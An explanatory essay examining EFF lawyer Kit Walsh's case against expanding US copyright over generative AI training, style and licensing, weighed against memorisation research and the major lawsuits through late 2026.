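# Kit Walsh's case against expanding copyright in response to generative AI

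## Kit Walsh, the disputed proposals and the copyright law behind them

Developers train a generative AI model to produce images, text or music by having it analyse a very large collection of existing works and adjusting its internal numbers accordingly. Many of those works are under copyright, and developers have often used them without asking the owners. Since early 2023 artists, photo agencies and publishers have sued over the practice in the United States, and the US Copyright Office has asked the public whether the law should change. Kit Walsh, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US nonprofit that defends civil liberties online, argues that giving copyright owners new powers over AI would be a mistake and would hurt artists in particular.

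Walsh directs EFF's legal projects on AI and access to knowledge, and EFF's staff list still gave her that post in August 2026. According to *Kit Walsh*, her biography on EFF's website, she has worked there for more than ten years. Before joining EFF, she litigated patent, trademark and copyright cases at a private firm, then led the civil liberties and patent work of Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic. She has a law degree from Harvard and a neuroscience degree from MIT, where she studied brain-computer interfaces. In January 2026, the technology policy site Techdirt ran an article by her on copyright threats against people who modify computer games.

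Walsh's case on generative AI comes from three EFF texts. In *How We Think About Copyright and AI Art* (3 April 2023), she divides an image generator's work into three stages (downloading images, storing information about them and producing new ones) and considers whether US copyright law forbids each one. *Comments of Electronic Frontier Foundation* (30 October 2023) contains numbered answers to the Copyright Office's questions about AI. Walsh submitted them on EFF's behalf, so they are the organisation's position as much as her own. The most personal of the three is the podcast interview "AI in Kitopia" (June 2024). "Kitopia" is Walsh's imaginary good society, where automation leaves people with less necessary work and a higher standard of living.

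People other than Walsh wrote much of what circulates as EFF's argument. Readers easily confuse her analysis with a companion post on the image market, which EFF published in April 2023, because she refers to it on who would profit from new rights. The prediction that large firms would write training rights into their standard contracts comes from that post. Walsh's colleague Corynne McSherry wrote two policy papers in July 2023, one on AI legislation in general, which Walsh cites, and one against a broad federal right of publicity. Tori Noble, another colleague, has written on the copyright question since 2025, recently with McSherry. In *EFF to Courts*, Noble and McSherry (2026) compared the present alarm with Hollywood's over the video recorder and portrait painters' over the camera.

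Walsh argues that US law already permits most training, and that the limits on copyright which make it lawful are the same ones human artists rely on when they learn from each other. In her view, removing those limits would hurt artists, researchers and search engines, and would give control of the technology to companies that already have large catalogues or the money to buy access to them. She does not dispute the harm that makes artists want to expand copyright. In the 2023 analysis she called their fear of being undercut understandable in an already precarious trade, and on the EFF podcast she said that artists deserve to make a living. But she told the Copyright Office that lost livelihoods need "broader and more flexible tools than copyright law".

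Walsh's concession covers only the low end of creative markets, such as stock photography, where Walsh expected the damage to fall. Walsh thought more inventive work was safe. That estimate describes the generators of 2023 and 2024, and it is no reason to expect that such work will stay safe from later ones.

### The legal terms

Four ideas from US copyright law do most of the work in the dispute.

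| Term | Meaning | An everyday case |
|---|---|---|
| Idea/expression distinction | Copyright protects how someone expresses something, not the facts, ideas or common motifs in it | Anyone may draw a cat with four legs and a tail, but may not sell copies of someone else's cat cartoon |
| Derivative work | A work based on an earlier one, which the earlier work's owner may control | A Spanish translation of an English novel |
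| Substantial similarity | The degree of likeness in protected expression that a work must have to another before it infringes | Drawing eyes the way a favourite illustrator does falls short of it; redrawing a whole page of that illustrator's comic does not |
| Fair use | The rule that some copying needs no permission; courts weigh its purpose, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market | Recording a television programme at home to watch it later |

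To decide whether a new picture infringes, a court first sets aside whatever copyright does not protect, then asks whether what remains is substantially similar to the earlier work. Even if it is, the court may find the use fair. Walsh illustrates the second step with a ten-line summary of a 15,000-line epic, which would not exist without the epic but contains too little of its expression to count as a derivative work.

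Training does not fit this sequence neatly. To build a training set, a developer downloads whole works, and a complete copy is clearly similar to the original. Walsh accepts that this step may involve the reproduction right, which is the owner's control over copying, but she defends it as fair use. A search engine also copies pages to analyse and index them, and she argues that a copy made on the way to a lawful result is usually lawful too. The rule on similarity can therefore protect a model's output, and perhaps the model itself, but the copies made at the start are lawful only if they count as fair use. That question was still before the courts on 30 October 2026, when EFF filed a brief on it in the litigation against OpenAI (McSherry and Noble, 2026, *Rewriting Copyright Law for Generative AI Would Hurt Everyone*).

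### The two complaints of early 2023

Walsh wrote the April 2023 analysis in response to two lawsuits over Stable Diffusion, an image generator that the London company Stability AI released in August 2022. Stability AI trained it on about five billion captioned images from the web, indexed by the German nonprofit LAION. The company released it as an open model, which anyone can download, run and modify.

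Three artists, Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz, filed the earlier suit in San Francisco on 13 January 2023. They sued Stability AI, as well as Midjourney and DeviantArt, whose image products they alleged relied on Stable Diffusion. They brought the suit on behalf of everyone in the United States with a copyright interest in any image used for the training.

Their complaint, the Joseph Saveri Law Firm's *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2023), rests on an account of how the software works. Training adds random visual noise to an image step by step and teaches the model to reverse the steps. The artists' lawyers inferred that the model keeps a compressed copy of every training image, as a JPEG keeps a slightly degraded copy of a photograph, and makes new pictures by blending those copies. They called the model a "21st-century collage tool". On this account, the model is a derivative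 work of every image in the training set, and so is each picture it produces, whatever it looks like.

Walsh rejects this account. The lawyers conceded that an output is unlikely to closely match any specific training image, which weakens their case considerably because likeness is the ordinary test for a derivative work. The concession is also hard to reconcile with their claim, later in the complaint, that the products can reproduce any training image at any time.

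The artists also wanted the companies held liable for users who sold imitations under an artist's name. They alleged that the companies had stripped out copyright notices and signatures, and they objected to the advertising of pictures "in the style of" named people. Matthew Butterick (2023), one of their lawyers, put the value of the taking at roughly $5 billion in *We’ve filed a lawsuit challenging Stable Diffusion*, assuming one dollar per image.

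The photo agency Getty Images (2023) sued Stability AI in Delaware on 3 February, a month after bringing a case in Britain, according to Bloomberg Government's *Getty Images Sues Stability AI Over Art Generator IP Violations* (2023). Getty alleged that Stability AI had copied more than 12 million photographs with their captions and metadata, and it listed 7,216 registered photographs as examples. Getty already sold licences for machine learning, and it said Stability AI had taken for free what other technology companies paid for and used it to build a competitor. Getty also sued under trademark law because Stable Diffusion's images sometimes include a garbled Getty watermark.

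Walsh's summary simplifies the two complaints. She wrote that Getty's case focuses on outputs and the artists' case does not. But the artists defined "derivative work" to cover the outputs as well as the software, and Getty Images also described the copying during training: the download, an encoded version, then further versions with noise added. If Getty had complained only of outputs, Walsh's reply that near-copies are very rare would almost defeat its copyright claim. Answering the claim about training copies requires the fair use defence, which she makes elsewhere in the same analysis. She was more accurate in saying that Getty offered little evidence of lookalike pictures. The agency printed one of its photographs next to a generated image, but it pointed to the watermark.

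### Three changes, and the word "expansion"

Walsh opposes several changes that people tend to discuss as one. One is a right to control training, which would let a copyright owner forbid the analysis of a work even if the model never produced anything resembling it. Walsh told the Copyright Office that nobody can opt out of fair use, and that developers should need consent only for uses that would otherwise infringe.

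A right over style would apply to an AI system's output. The Office had asked whether the law should stop AI systems from imitating a particular artist's style. Walsh replied that the existing test already forbids a lot of mostly original work, such as sequels and new stories about someone else's characters, and that "style" is too elusive to restrict further. Neither lawsuit asked for a copyright in style as such. The artists complained about imitation of their style under the right of publicity, which covers the commercial use of a person's name and identity. Walsh worries that their copyright theory would restrict style anyway. If a work can be derivative without being substantially similar to anything, a human illustrator who borrows a way of drawing eyes is at risk too.

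A licensing requirement would make developers get permission from, or pay, the owners of the works they train on. Giving owners a right over training would create such a requirement by itself, but a legislature could also order payment without letting any owner refuse. Walsh does not distinguish between the two. Asked about the economic effect of licensing, she described the effect of requiring authorisation. She said that finding every owner is not feasible, since copyright attaches automatically to every amateur snapshot, and that only companies with their own stock of images, or a deal with such a company, could comply. At least her objection about finding owners and asking them first would not apply to payment without a veto.

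Rightsholders deny that they are asking for anything new. Midjourney's founder, David Holz, said that no laws dealt specifically with training on material from the internet. The artists' lawyers called this false in their complaint, and Butterick offered to help Holz learn about the "many state and federal laws" that protect artists. Walsh also says she is defending existing law. She told the Copyright Office that it was flexible enough and that Congress should let the courts apply it.

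"Copyright expansion" here means a change that gives owners control over uses they could not previously forbid. A right over training fits that definition only if owners cannot already forbid training, which is disputed. The label is easier to defend for a right over style, where the existing rule on similarity is fairly clear. It also has some judicial support for claims about the removal of copyright notices, which both 2023 suits raised under section 1202 of the copyright statute. EFF's Joe Mullin reported in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* (2026) that a federal appeals court refused in September 2026 to extend that section to create a new source of liability.

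### Why Walsh calls copyright a severe tool

Walsh gave the length of copyright terms as a reason for Congress not to rush to legislate about a technology that was changing so fast. Copyright in an individual's work lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, so if an illustrator draws a picture in 2026 and dies in 2070, the picture stays protected until the end of 2140. For works that employees make as part of their job, which include many of Getty's photographs, the term is 95 years from publication or 120 from creation, whichever ends first.

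The other reason she gave was the size of the damages. Under section 504 of the Copyright Act, an owner can choose statutory damages, which require no proof of loss. These ordinarily range from $750 to $30,000 for each work infringed, but a court may award up to $150,000 per work if the infringement was wilful, or as little as $200 if the infringer had no reason to know they were infringing. For Getty's 7,216 listed photographs, damages would be about $5.4 million at the ordinary minimum and just over $1 billion at the maximum for wilful infringement. Someone who infringed 100 pictures would ordinarily owe at least $75,000. Walsh was talking about people like that when she told the EFF podcast that copyright's penalties amount to "a financial death sentence" for the typical American.

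Owners can generally claim these damages only if they registered the work before the infringement began, a condition that Getty Images acknowledged in its own claim. The Joseph Saveri Law Firm listed registrations for only one of the three artists who sued, Andersen. An agency that routinely registers its photographs can threaten a developer with the full range of these damages, while a painter who never registered has to prove what the copying cost. Walsh does not make this point, but it helps her case because it suggests that the harshest part of the law is most useful to the best organised owners.

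The severity of copyright's penalties is also why artists turn to it, as Walsh admits. Stability AI was worth about $1 billion when the artists sued it, and few other legal claims available to a freelance illustrator would worry a company that size. Walsh's objection is strongest against applying existing copyright, with its full term and penalties, to AI training, but it is much weaker against a separate right with a short term and modest fixed payments, which Congress could create.

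## Why Walsh says training and style should stay outside copyright

Walsh divides an image generator's work into three stages. At nearly every stage, she concludes that the developer either took nothing protected by copyright or made fair use of what it took.

### Collecting images and storing observations

In the 2023 analysis for EFF, Walsh defends downloading works for training as a necessary step towards making lawful new works. Courts have reasoned this way before, and the *Amicus Curiae Brief of the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which Walsh did not sign, lists decisions that allowed copying for image search, book search and plagiarism detection.

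None of those tools produced pictures or books that compete with the ones copied, and rightsholders base much of their case on that difference. Walsh counts the new works in the developer's favour. She cites Google v. Oracle, a 2021 Supreme Court decision about reused programming code, to support the idea that copying is more likely to be fair when it helps others create.

Walsh also assumes that anyone could view the training images on the web. She does not address pirated collections. *Training on Trial* (2026) recounts how two federal judges in California later disagreed about those. In Bartz v. Anthropic (June 2025), a suit by authors against the developer of the Claude models, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use but building a library of pirated copies was not. In Kadrey v. Meta, decided the same week, Judge Vince Chhabria did not treat the pirated source as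 decisive.

Training turns the collection into a model, which Walsh describes as a set of observations about how arrangements of pixels go with the words in captions. She gives three reasons why the model is probably not a derivative work of every image it was trained on. It is not substantially similar to them. Much of what it records is common property, such as wavy lines to show shaking. And whatever protected expression it takes from any one picture may be too little to matter legally. If a court disagreed on all three, she would still defend the model as fair use, comparing it to reverse engineering.

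She backs the argument with some arithmetic about Stable Diffusion:

4,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 5,000,000,000 images = 0.8 bytes per image

A byte holds about one letter of text, while even a tiny image file takes up thousands of bytes. The model therefore cannot contain a copy of every training image, and the artists' comparison with a JPEG fails. The number of images is open to dispute, but *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) puts it at 160 million, which raises the average to 25 bytes per image, still far too few for a copy.

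But an average cannot rule out copies of some images. A four-gigabyte model could store 40,000 ordinary photographs of 100 kilobytes each, and nothing else, and still average 0.8 bytes per training image. Walsh recognized this. She explicitly set aside the question of whether the model stores a copy of any picture and turned to research on what the model produces.

### How often models reproduce what they trained on

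Walsh wrote that even when a prompt is designed to make a generator duplicate a training image, the chance that it will is "literally less than one in a million". She concluded that at most a handful of rightsholders might have a claim. She didn't name a study, but the figures fit the one by Nasr and colleagues.

The researchers took the 350,000 images that recurred most often in Stable Diffusion's training data and used each caption as a prompt to generate 500 pictures, 175 million in all. Each picture starts from different random noise, so the results should normally differ. When at least 10 of the 500 were nearly identical, the researchers suspected memorisation and compared the result with the training image. They confirmed 94 copies with an automatic measure and found more by eye, for a total of 109.

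Dividing the 94 copied images by the 175 million generated pictures gives roughly one in 1.9 million, which is presumably the source of Walsh's figure. This counts each copied image once, although the generator produced each one at least ten times. So at least 940 of the pictures, or about five in a million, were near-copies. One in 3,700 captions eventually yielded a copy. Walsh therefore understated how often a determined user could get a copy. Her figure may be too high for ordinary use, though, because the researchers tried only the captions most likely to work.

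The rate also varied a lot between models. Imagen, a larger Google model, reproduced 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated images the team tried and 3 of 500 unusual images that appeared only once in its training data, so an image does not always have to be duplicated for a model to reproduce it. Stable Diffusion reproduced none of 10,000 such unusual images. Of the pictures the team did recover from Stable Diffusion, 58% were photographs of a recognisable person, and most of the rest were products, logos or posters. That fits Walsh's guess that the illustrators who sued were unlikely to be among the few with a claim of this kind.

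Walsh expected developers to reduce the problem by removing duplicates from their training data. The survey *Responsible Diffusion* (2025) supports her on that, but removing duplicates does not eliminate the problem. Webster (2023) found in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* that newer generators still produced largely intact copies of training images after their developers had de-duplicated the data.

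Language models are a harder case for her. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 open models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection. They gave a model 50 tokens (words or parts of words) from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50, then moved ten characters along and repeated the calculation. They counted a passage as memorised if that probability was at least one in a thousand.

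On average, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of the passages sampled from the collection, but it had memorised practically all of *1984* and could produce nearly the whole first Harry Potter book from its opening words. It had memorised far less of most books, and no model had memorised even 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff against Meta. An average can be low even when a few works are memorised almost whole, and the bytes-per-image sum has the same weakness. Commercial safeguards do not always prevent extraction either. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, recovered nearly all of two in-copyright books from one commercial model, though most attempts across four models yielded a tenth of a book or less.

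The book studies do not refute Walsh's 2023 analysis, which was about image generators, but they undercut her broader statement to the Copyright Office that the outputs of AI models generally reflect a "vanishingly small portion" of the training data. They also count against EFF's (2026) August claim that each work matters less to the output as the training set grows. Llama 3.1 70B trained on about ten times as much text as the older Llama 1 65B, yet at a threshold of one in a hundred, it could reproduce passages covering 91% of the Harry Potter book, against 25% for the older model.

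The artists' claim that a model is a copy of everything in its training set still looks wrong, but the owner of a very famous book has a serious argument that some models contain the book. Foreign courts have split on whether models contain copies of works they were trained on. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of memorised song lyrics, a ruling that was under appeal when Ahmed and colleagues wrote. The High Court in London held in Getty's British case that Stable Diffusion stores no copies.

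### Who is liable for a copy

Walsh bases liability on who did the copying. She told the Copyright Office that a user who has a particular work in mind and steers the generator towards it is the infringer, even if the work was never in the training data. A user who gets a near-copy by accident hasn't copied the work and should not be liable. She thought developers should rarely be liable for what their users do, because the 1984 Sony ruling on video recorders protects the makers of products with substantial lawful uses.

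One awkward case is a user who asks for a portrait and receives a memorised photograph. On Walsh's account the user is innocent, and the protected expression came from the developer's training. Walsh accepted that the owner of an image "actually reproduced this way" would have the strongest suit against a generator, so she left room for holding the developer directly responsible. She may be too hopeful that innocent users would escape liability, because the law sets a reduced minimum award for people who had no reason to know they were infringing, which suggests that ignorance alone is not a defence.

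Courts are now dealing with this problem in Concord v. Anthropic, a suit by music publishers. According to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026), the publishers want a ruling that Anthropic infringed the lyrics of 499 songs both by training on them and through Claude's outputs. Anthropic replies that users cause any lyric outputs, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). This argument is close to Walsh's position, but it is more persuasive when a user asks for the lyrics of a named song than when a user asks for something new and receives existing lyrics.

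### The eyes example

Walsh uses the example of an illustrator who borrows a way of drawing eyes to argue against the theory that a work can be derivative without substantial similarity to the original. Artists borrow like this in classes and from each other, and the similarity requirement makes it legally safe.

She is right about that theory, and Judge William Orrick had similar doubts in the artists' case. On 30 October 2023, the day Walsh filed her comments with the Copyright Office, he wrote that he was not convinced the derivative-work claims could survive without allegations of substantial similarity.

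The example has much less force against a rule that applies only to machines. An illustrator who studies how another artist draws eyes does not download five billion pictures, and Congress could regulate the downloading without restricting the studying. Walsh would have to answer that the two are alike in the way that matters, because both take only unprotected features. Judges disagree about the comparison. Alsup likened the authors' complaint about competing works to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well. Chhabria thought the analogy was poor because teaching schoolchildren does not let a single person produce enormous numbers of competing works.

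### Style, names and opting out

Walsh opposes any right over style. Besides the objections she gave the Copyright Office, she points out that a generator learns an artist's style partly from other people's pictures that their makers or viewers have labelled "in the style of" that artist. A right for the named artist would therefore also cover what imitators had lawfully contributed.

The legal scholar Benjamin Sobel (2024), in *Elements of Style*, argues that the rule against protecting style is misleading. Judges who compare two works often rely on features that most people would call style. In 1987, a New York federal court held that the poster for the film *Moscow on the Hudson* infringed Saul Steinberg's *New Yorker* cover of the view west from Manhattan, and the judge called style one ingredient of expression. Walsh's boundary is therefore less clear than she suggests, and an artist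 may have a claim under existing law against a very close imitation. But the court compared one picture with another, and did not give Steinberg the control over his general manner of drawing that a right over style would provide.

Walsh is more open to legal protection for names. Asked whether Congress should create a federal right of publicity, she said yes, but only if it were sharply limited and replaced broader state laws. She would protect people against false commercial endorsement on privacy grounds. She argues that state courts and legislatures have gone much further, citing among other examples a claim over portable toilets sold as "Here's Johnny", the catchphrase that introduced the television host Johnny Carson.

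She also wanted Congress to specify that the right is not intellectual property. Section 230 shields websites from liability for what users post, except in intellectual property claims, and Walsh feared that sites exposed to such claims would remove lawful speech. Her version would help an illustrator whose name a company used to suggest an endorsement, but it would not cover an unlabelled picture in the illustrator's style.

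Walsh's answer that nobody can opt out of fair use assumes that training is fair use, so it cannot help settle whether it is. The answer also does not bind legislators. European Union law has let rightsholders reserve their works from commercial data mining since 2019. Walsh argued that the United States should not copy foreign laws without allowing for its stronger protection of speech.

### Market dilution

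The most serious challenge to Walsh's fair use argument, the theory of market dilution, developed after she wrote. Under this theory, training harms a work's market because the model can fill that market with competing works that copy nothing protected. In 2023 the Copyright Office asked whether courts should look at the market for a particular work, for all of an author's works, or for the general class of works. Walsh answered in one sentence that the statute refers to the market for "the copyrighted work".

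The Office took a broader view in its pre-publication report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (May 2025). It reasoned that the statute covers any effect on a work's market, and that thousands of AI-written romance novels would probably reduce sales of the human-written ones used in training, though it admitted that this was uncharted territory. The Office also thought that imitating style could do this kind of harm without substantial similarity, so style could count against a developer even though copyright doesn't protect it.

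Walsh's textual point does not settle this. The statute does direct courts to consider the market for a particular work, but a particular romance novel can lose sales to a thousand others that don't resemble it. Walsh still needs to explain why losses from lawful competition should not count.

A month after the report, Judge Alsup rejected the dilution theory and Judge Chhabria accepted it. Chhabria expected it to defeat many fair use defences, yet he ruled for Meta. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) explains that he found Meta's use highly transformative, so the authors had to win decisively on market harm, and they had offered no evidence of it. The law professor Edward Lee told a Senate committee that he disagreed with Chhabria on dilution and that the passage was dicta, remarks that were not needed for the decision and do not bind other courts (Lee, 2025). The AI Coalition for Data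 Integrity and WGAW, a screenwriters' union, however, called dilution a recognised harm in a brief in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*.

EFF's lawyers supplied the missing reason in their April 2026 brief in Concord, where they argued that copyright protects only an author's expression, so a loss matters only if it comes from the use of that expression. They were answering the publishers' complaint about streaming royalties, which services divide according to each owner's share of plays. Suppose a publisher's songs get 10 of every 100 plays. If AI songs add another 25 plays and total royalties stay the same, the publisher's share drops from 10% to 8%, even though nobody has copied a line of its songs. EFF relies on the Google Books case, where an appeals court accepted that readers might find a fact in a displayed snippet and not buy the book, but held that such a loss did not count.

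This is a better argument than Walsh's, and it fits her account of what copyright is for. The brief is less convincing when it adds that songs made by Claude's users are irrelevant because the use at issue is Anthropic's copying. Elsewhere in the brief, EFF counts the art people make with AI as a reason to find training fair, and Walsh did the same in 2023. If users' works count as a benefit of training, it is hard to see why a court should ignore any harm they do.

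Judges Alsup and Chhabria both sided with the developers on a related point. They refused to count the licence fees that authors could have charged for training, because doing so would assume that authors held the right in dispute.

### The cases in December 2026

Williams (2026) reported in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* that US courts had still not settled the training question in early November 2026. Alsup's and Chhabria's decisions do not bind other judges. In June, the authors who lost to Meta asked for permission to appeal, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*.

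In Concord, Judge Eumi Lee heard argument on 21 October but did not rule that day (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics*, 2026). She seemed open to treating "mash-up" lyrics as fair use, but nine days later she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the kinds of output at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. In the Mosaic litigation, where authors are suing Databricks and its subsidiary MosaicML over the use of Books3, the judge will hear the fair use motions on 18 December (PayAuthors' *Summary judgment hearing in the authors' Books3 suit against Databricks and MosaicML*, 2026).

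The largest test is in New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is overseeing about a dozen combined suits against OpenAI and Microsoft. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that both sides asked him in September to decide fair use without a trial, and that he has accepted 56 outside briefs. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that several of them argue against market dilution, and that OpenAI has cited one from the US government to support its case.

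The two suits that prompted Walsh's analysis have moved more slowly. The artists rewrote their complaint, and in August 2024 Orrick let them pursue the claim that Stable Diffusion itself contains copies of their work. Walsh had thought this theory the weakest. Getty dropped its Delaware case in August 2025 and filed again in California. By then, no court had ruled on fair use in either suit.

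## Why a licensing requirement could favour the largest companies

Walsh expects that if a court or Congress required developers to license their training data, the companies with the most money and the largest archives would gain an advantage. Walsh told the Copyright Office that no developer could trace all the amateurs whose snapshots are automatically under copyright.

Developers would have to drop those works and rely on archives they own or can buy access to. Walsh predicted the higher prices, worse service and poorer security that usually follow when competition is weak. She also expected the tools to be trained on a narrower range of work and to let users express less.

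The argument combines two obstacles, finding the owners and paying them. The evidence for the first is much better than for the second.

### What the data would cost

Butterick estimated damages at $1 an image, or $5 billion in all. Emad Mostaque, then Stability AI's chief executive, put the computing cost of training Stable Diffusion at about $600,000. Butterick's figure was not a licence fee, but a fee at the same rate would have been more than 8,000 times the computing cost.

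Images sell for much less than that in bulk. Reuters reported in April 2024 that the stock site Freepik had licensed most of its 200 million images to two large technology companies for 2 to 4 cents each, and that the photo host Photobucket was discussing prices from 5 cents to $1. The bill also depends on how many images the developer used. The memorisation researchers counted 160 million for Stable Diffusion, far fewer than the five billion cited in the lawsuits.

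| Price per image | 160 million images | 5 billion images |
|---|---|---|
| 2 cents | $3.2 million | $100 million |
| 4 cents | $6.4 million | $200 million |
| $1 | $160 million | $5 billion |

The lowest of these costs is at most a thousandth of Butterick's figure. Stability AI, which raised about $100 million from investors in October 2022, could have paid it, but a university group or a few volunteers could not. Even the low prices would therefore reduce the number of developers, though not to a handful of very large companies.

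But Freepik's price is for a single contract covering a huge archive. Nobody offers that price for the same number of pictures owned by many different people, because finding each owner costs more than the picture is worth. One minute of a clerk's time at $15 an hour costs 25 cents, about six times Freepik's top price per picture. Walsh's argument is strongest when it rests on this search cost, and it would then hold even if every owner were willing to sell for a penny.

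Text is more expensive. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in July 2025 that Amazon would pay the *New York Times* $20 million to $25 million a year to use its journalism in AI. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over pirated books, roughly $3,000 for each of about 500,000 titles. At that rate, 200,000 books, about as many as in Books3, would cost $600 million. The settlement is a poor guide to ordinary prices because Anthropic was paying for past piracy under the threat of statutory damages, but few startups could afford even a tenth of that $600 million.

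The Copyright Alliance, which lobbies for copyright owners, sees a licensing market that works. It told the US government in March 2025 that licensing deals were multiplying, and that developers should treat data as a business cost like chips and cloud computing. It named more than 20 organisations involved in licensing, including Elsevier, Getty Images, Universal Music Group and News Corp. Most of them control large catalogues or act for many owners. The list shows that a developer with money can license a great deal of good material, but it gives little indication of whether a small developer can, and it doesn't cover the amateurs Walsh had in mind.

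### Open models and hobbyists

Walsh told the Copyright Office that truly open models promote competition because other people can adapt them cheaply. A licensing requirement would put the developers of these models at a disadvantage, because a company that charges for access can recover a licence fee from its customers, while a group that gives its model away has no such income. The group also cannot recall the copies if a copyright owner later ends the licence. EFF also expects private deals to entrench the companies that arrived earliest with the most funding.

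A licensing requirement would also affect people who only use the tools. In its 2023 post on the image market, EFF gave the examples of someone illustrating a weekly role-playing game and a child making a comic from text prompts. Such people could still pay for a generator trained on licensed pictures, so EFF went too far in saying they would be barred from using AI to express themselves. But they would lose the free models they can modify, and they would have to accept whatever limits the remaining companies set. EFF noted that large commercial services already refused prompts that might produce nudity, although nudes have a long history in art.

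### Research, and the charge of data laundering

Scholars also copy works in bulk to analyse them by computer, a practice called text and data mining. A historian might trace a word through a million newspaper pages. EFF's *Comments of the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2025), which McSherry submitted, warned that a new licensing regime could make such research prohibitively complicated and expensive.

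Christian Handke, Lucie Guibault and Joan-Josep Vallbé tested a version of this claim in *Is Europe Falling Behind in Data Mining?* (2015). They used records of published academic articles to compare countries where researchers needed the copyright owner's express consent to mine works with countries where they did not. Data mining made up a significantly smaller share of research output where consent was necessary. Among the countries that required consent, those with a stronger rule of law had even less mining research, as one would expect if researchers were obeying a restrictive law. However, these findings are correlations, and the countries also differ in language, funding and scientific specialisms. The study also covers academic mining rather than the training of commercial AI generators.

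EFF used weaker examples in a post on the dangers of expanding copyright. It cited AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and the analysis of telescope data. AlphaFold was trained mainly on a database of protein structures that anyone may use freely, so a requirement to license copyrighted works would barely have affected it. Such a requirement poses a much greater risk to historians and linguists.

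Congress could spare researchers, however, by exempting research and requiring licences only for commercial training. In the European Union, copyright owners can already opt out of commercial text and data mining but cannot stop research organisations from mining their works. EFF's concern for researchers is therefore a reason to draft a licensing law carefully, but not by itself a reason to reject one.

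Exempting research is difficult because companies can use the results commercially. The Copyright Office asked what should happen when companies adapt research models or datasets for commercial use, and whether it matters if a for-profit developer paid for the research. Walsh replied that companies have always used the results of noncommercial work. She wrote that when researchers produce knowledge that is available to all, it will rarely if ever be right to penalise them because others find it valuable.

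The technologist Andy Baio calls this "data laundering". In *AI Data Laundering* (2022) he argued that companies use academic and nonprofit partners to collect material when collecting it themselves would be harder to defend. His examples included Stable Diffusion, about which Butterick makes the same complaint. Stability AI helped fund LAION, the nonprofit that indexed the images, and then sold access to a generator trained on them.

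Walsh's rule partly answers this objection, because it protects the researchers but still requires a company that downloads the works again for its own training to justify its own copies. But a company can also pay a nonprofit to do the training and then take only the finished model, without copying any pictures itself. The objection is strongest where companies fund the research, and Walsh did not answer the Office's question about funding. A court could treat a nonprofit's copying as commercial if a company had paid for and directed it, which would leave most university research unaffected.

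### Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence

EFF's main example of copyright suppressing a competitor is a dispute involving Ross Intelligence. Three computer science students from the University of Toronto founded the company to build a search engine that answered plain-language legal questions with passages from judges' opinions. Nobody owns the opinions, and Ross had about ten million of them. Its software needed examples to learn which passages answered a question well, so Ross hired the contractor LegalEase to write about 25,000 memos. Each memo paired a question with four to six passages, graded from great to irrelevant.

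LegalEase's writers took thousands of their questions from headnotes, the short summaries of points of law that Thomson Reuters editors write for its Westlaw database. Ross's customers never saw the headnotes. Thomson Reuters had refused Ross's request for a licence. Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted Content Is Fair Use* says that Ross used LegalEase to get around the refusal.

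Thomson Reuters sued Ross in 2020, and Ross closed the next year, blaming the cost of the case. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, did not reject Ross's fair use defence until 2025. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, he counted the threat to Thomson Reuters' future sales of training data as a harm, which Judges Alsup and Chhabria later refused to do for the authors in their cases.

On 29 September 2026 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia upheld the ruling, becoming the first US appeals court to decide a fair use defence in a dispute over AI training, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The court held that the headnotes were creative enough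 for protection and that Ross had used them for a very similar purpose in order to compete directly with Westlaw. It refused a rehearing on 2 December, and Ross plans to ask the Supreme Court to take the case, according to Faisal's *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court* (2026).

The case supports EFF on two points. First, a company that controls useful data can refuse to license it to a rival, no matter how much the rival offers. Thomson Reuters had meanwhile used the same headnotes to train its own AI search tool. Second, a lawsuit can put a startup out of business long before a court rules.

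The Ross case is weak evidence for the rest of Walsh's argument. Ross needed permission from one well-known company, not from millions of strangers. Its software was not generative AI, a difference the court stressed, although Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* says that copyright lawyers expect litigants to test the reasoning on generative AI almost immediately. Ross also had an alternative, since the opinions were free and LegalEase could have written its questions from them with more effort. Thomson Reuters won under existing copyright law, so the case shows what a veto over training can do but not what expanding copyright would add.

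### Getty's own generator

In February 2023, Getty Images asked a US court to order the destruction of Stable Diffusion. That September it launched its own image generator, built with the chipmaker Nvidia and trained on Getty's library. EFF presents this as another case of an old gatekeeper using copyright against a new competitor.

The launch fits Walsh's prediction that companies with their own archives could comply with a licensing requirement. So does Firefly, the generator Adobe released the same year and trained largely on its stock-image collection. EFF had also pointed out that Getty's largest expense is paying photographers and other creative workers, so Getty would gain from a model that could replace some of their pictures.

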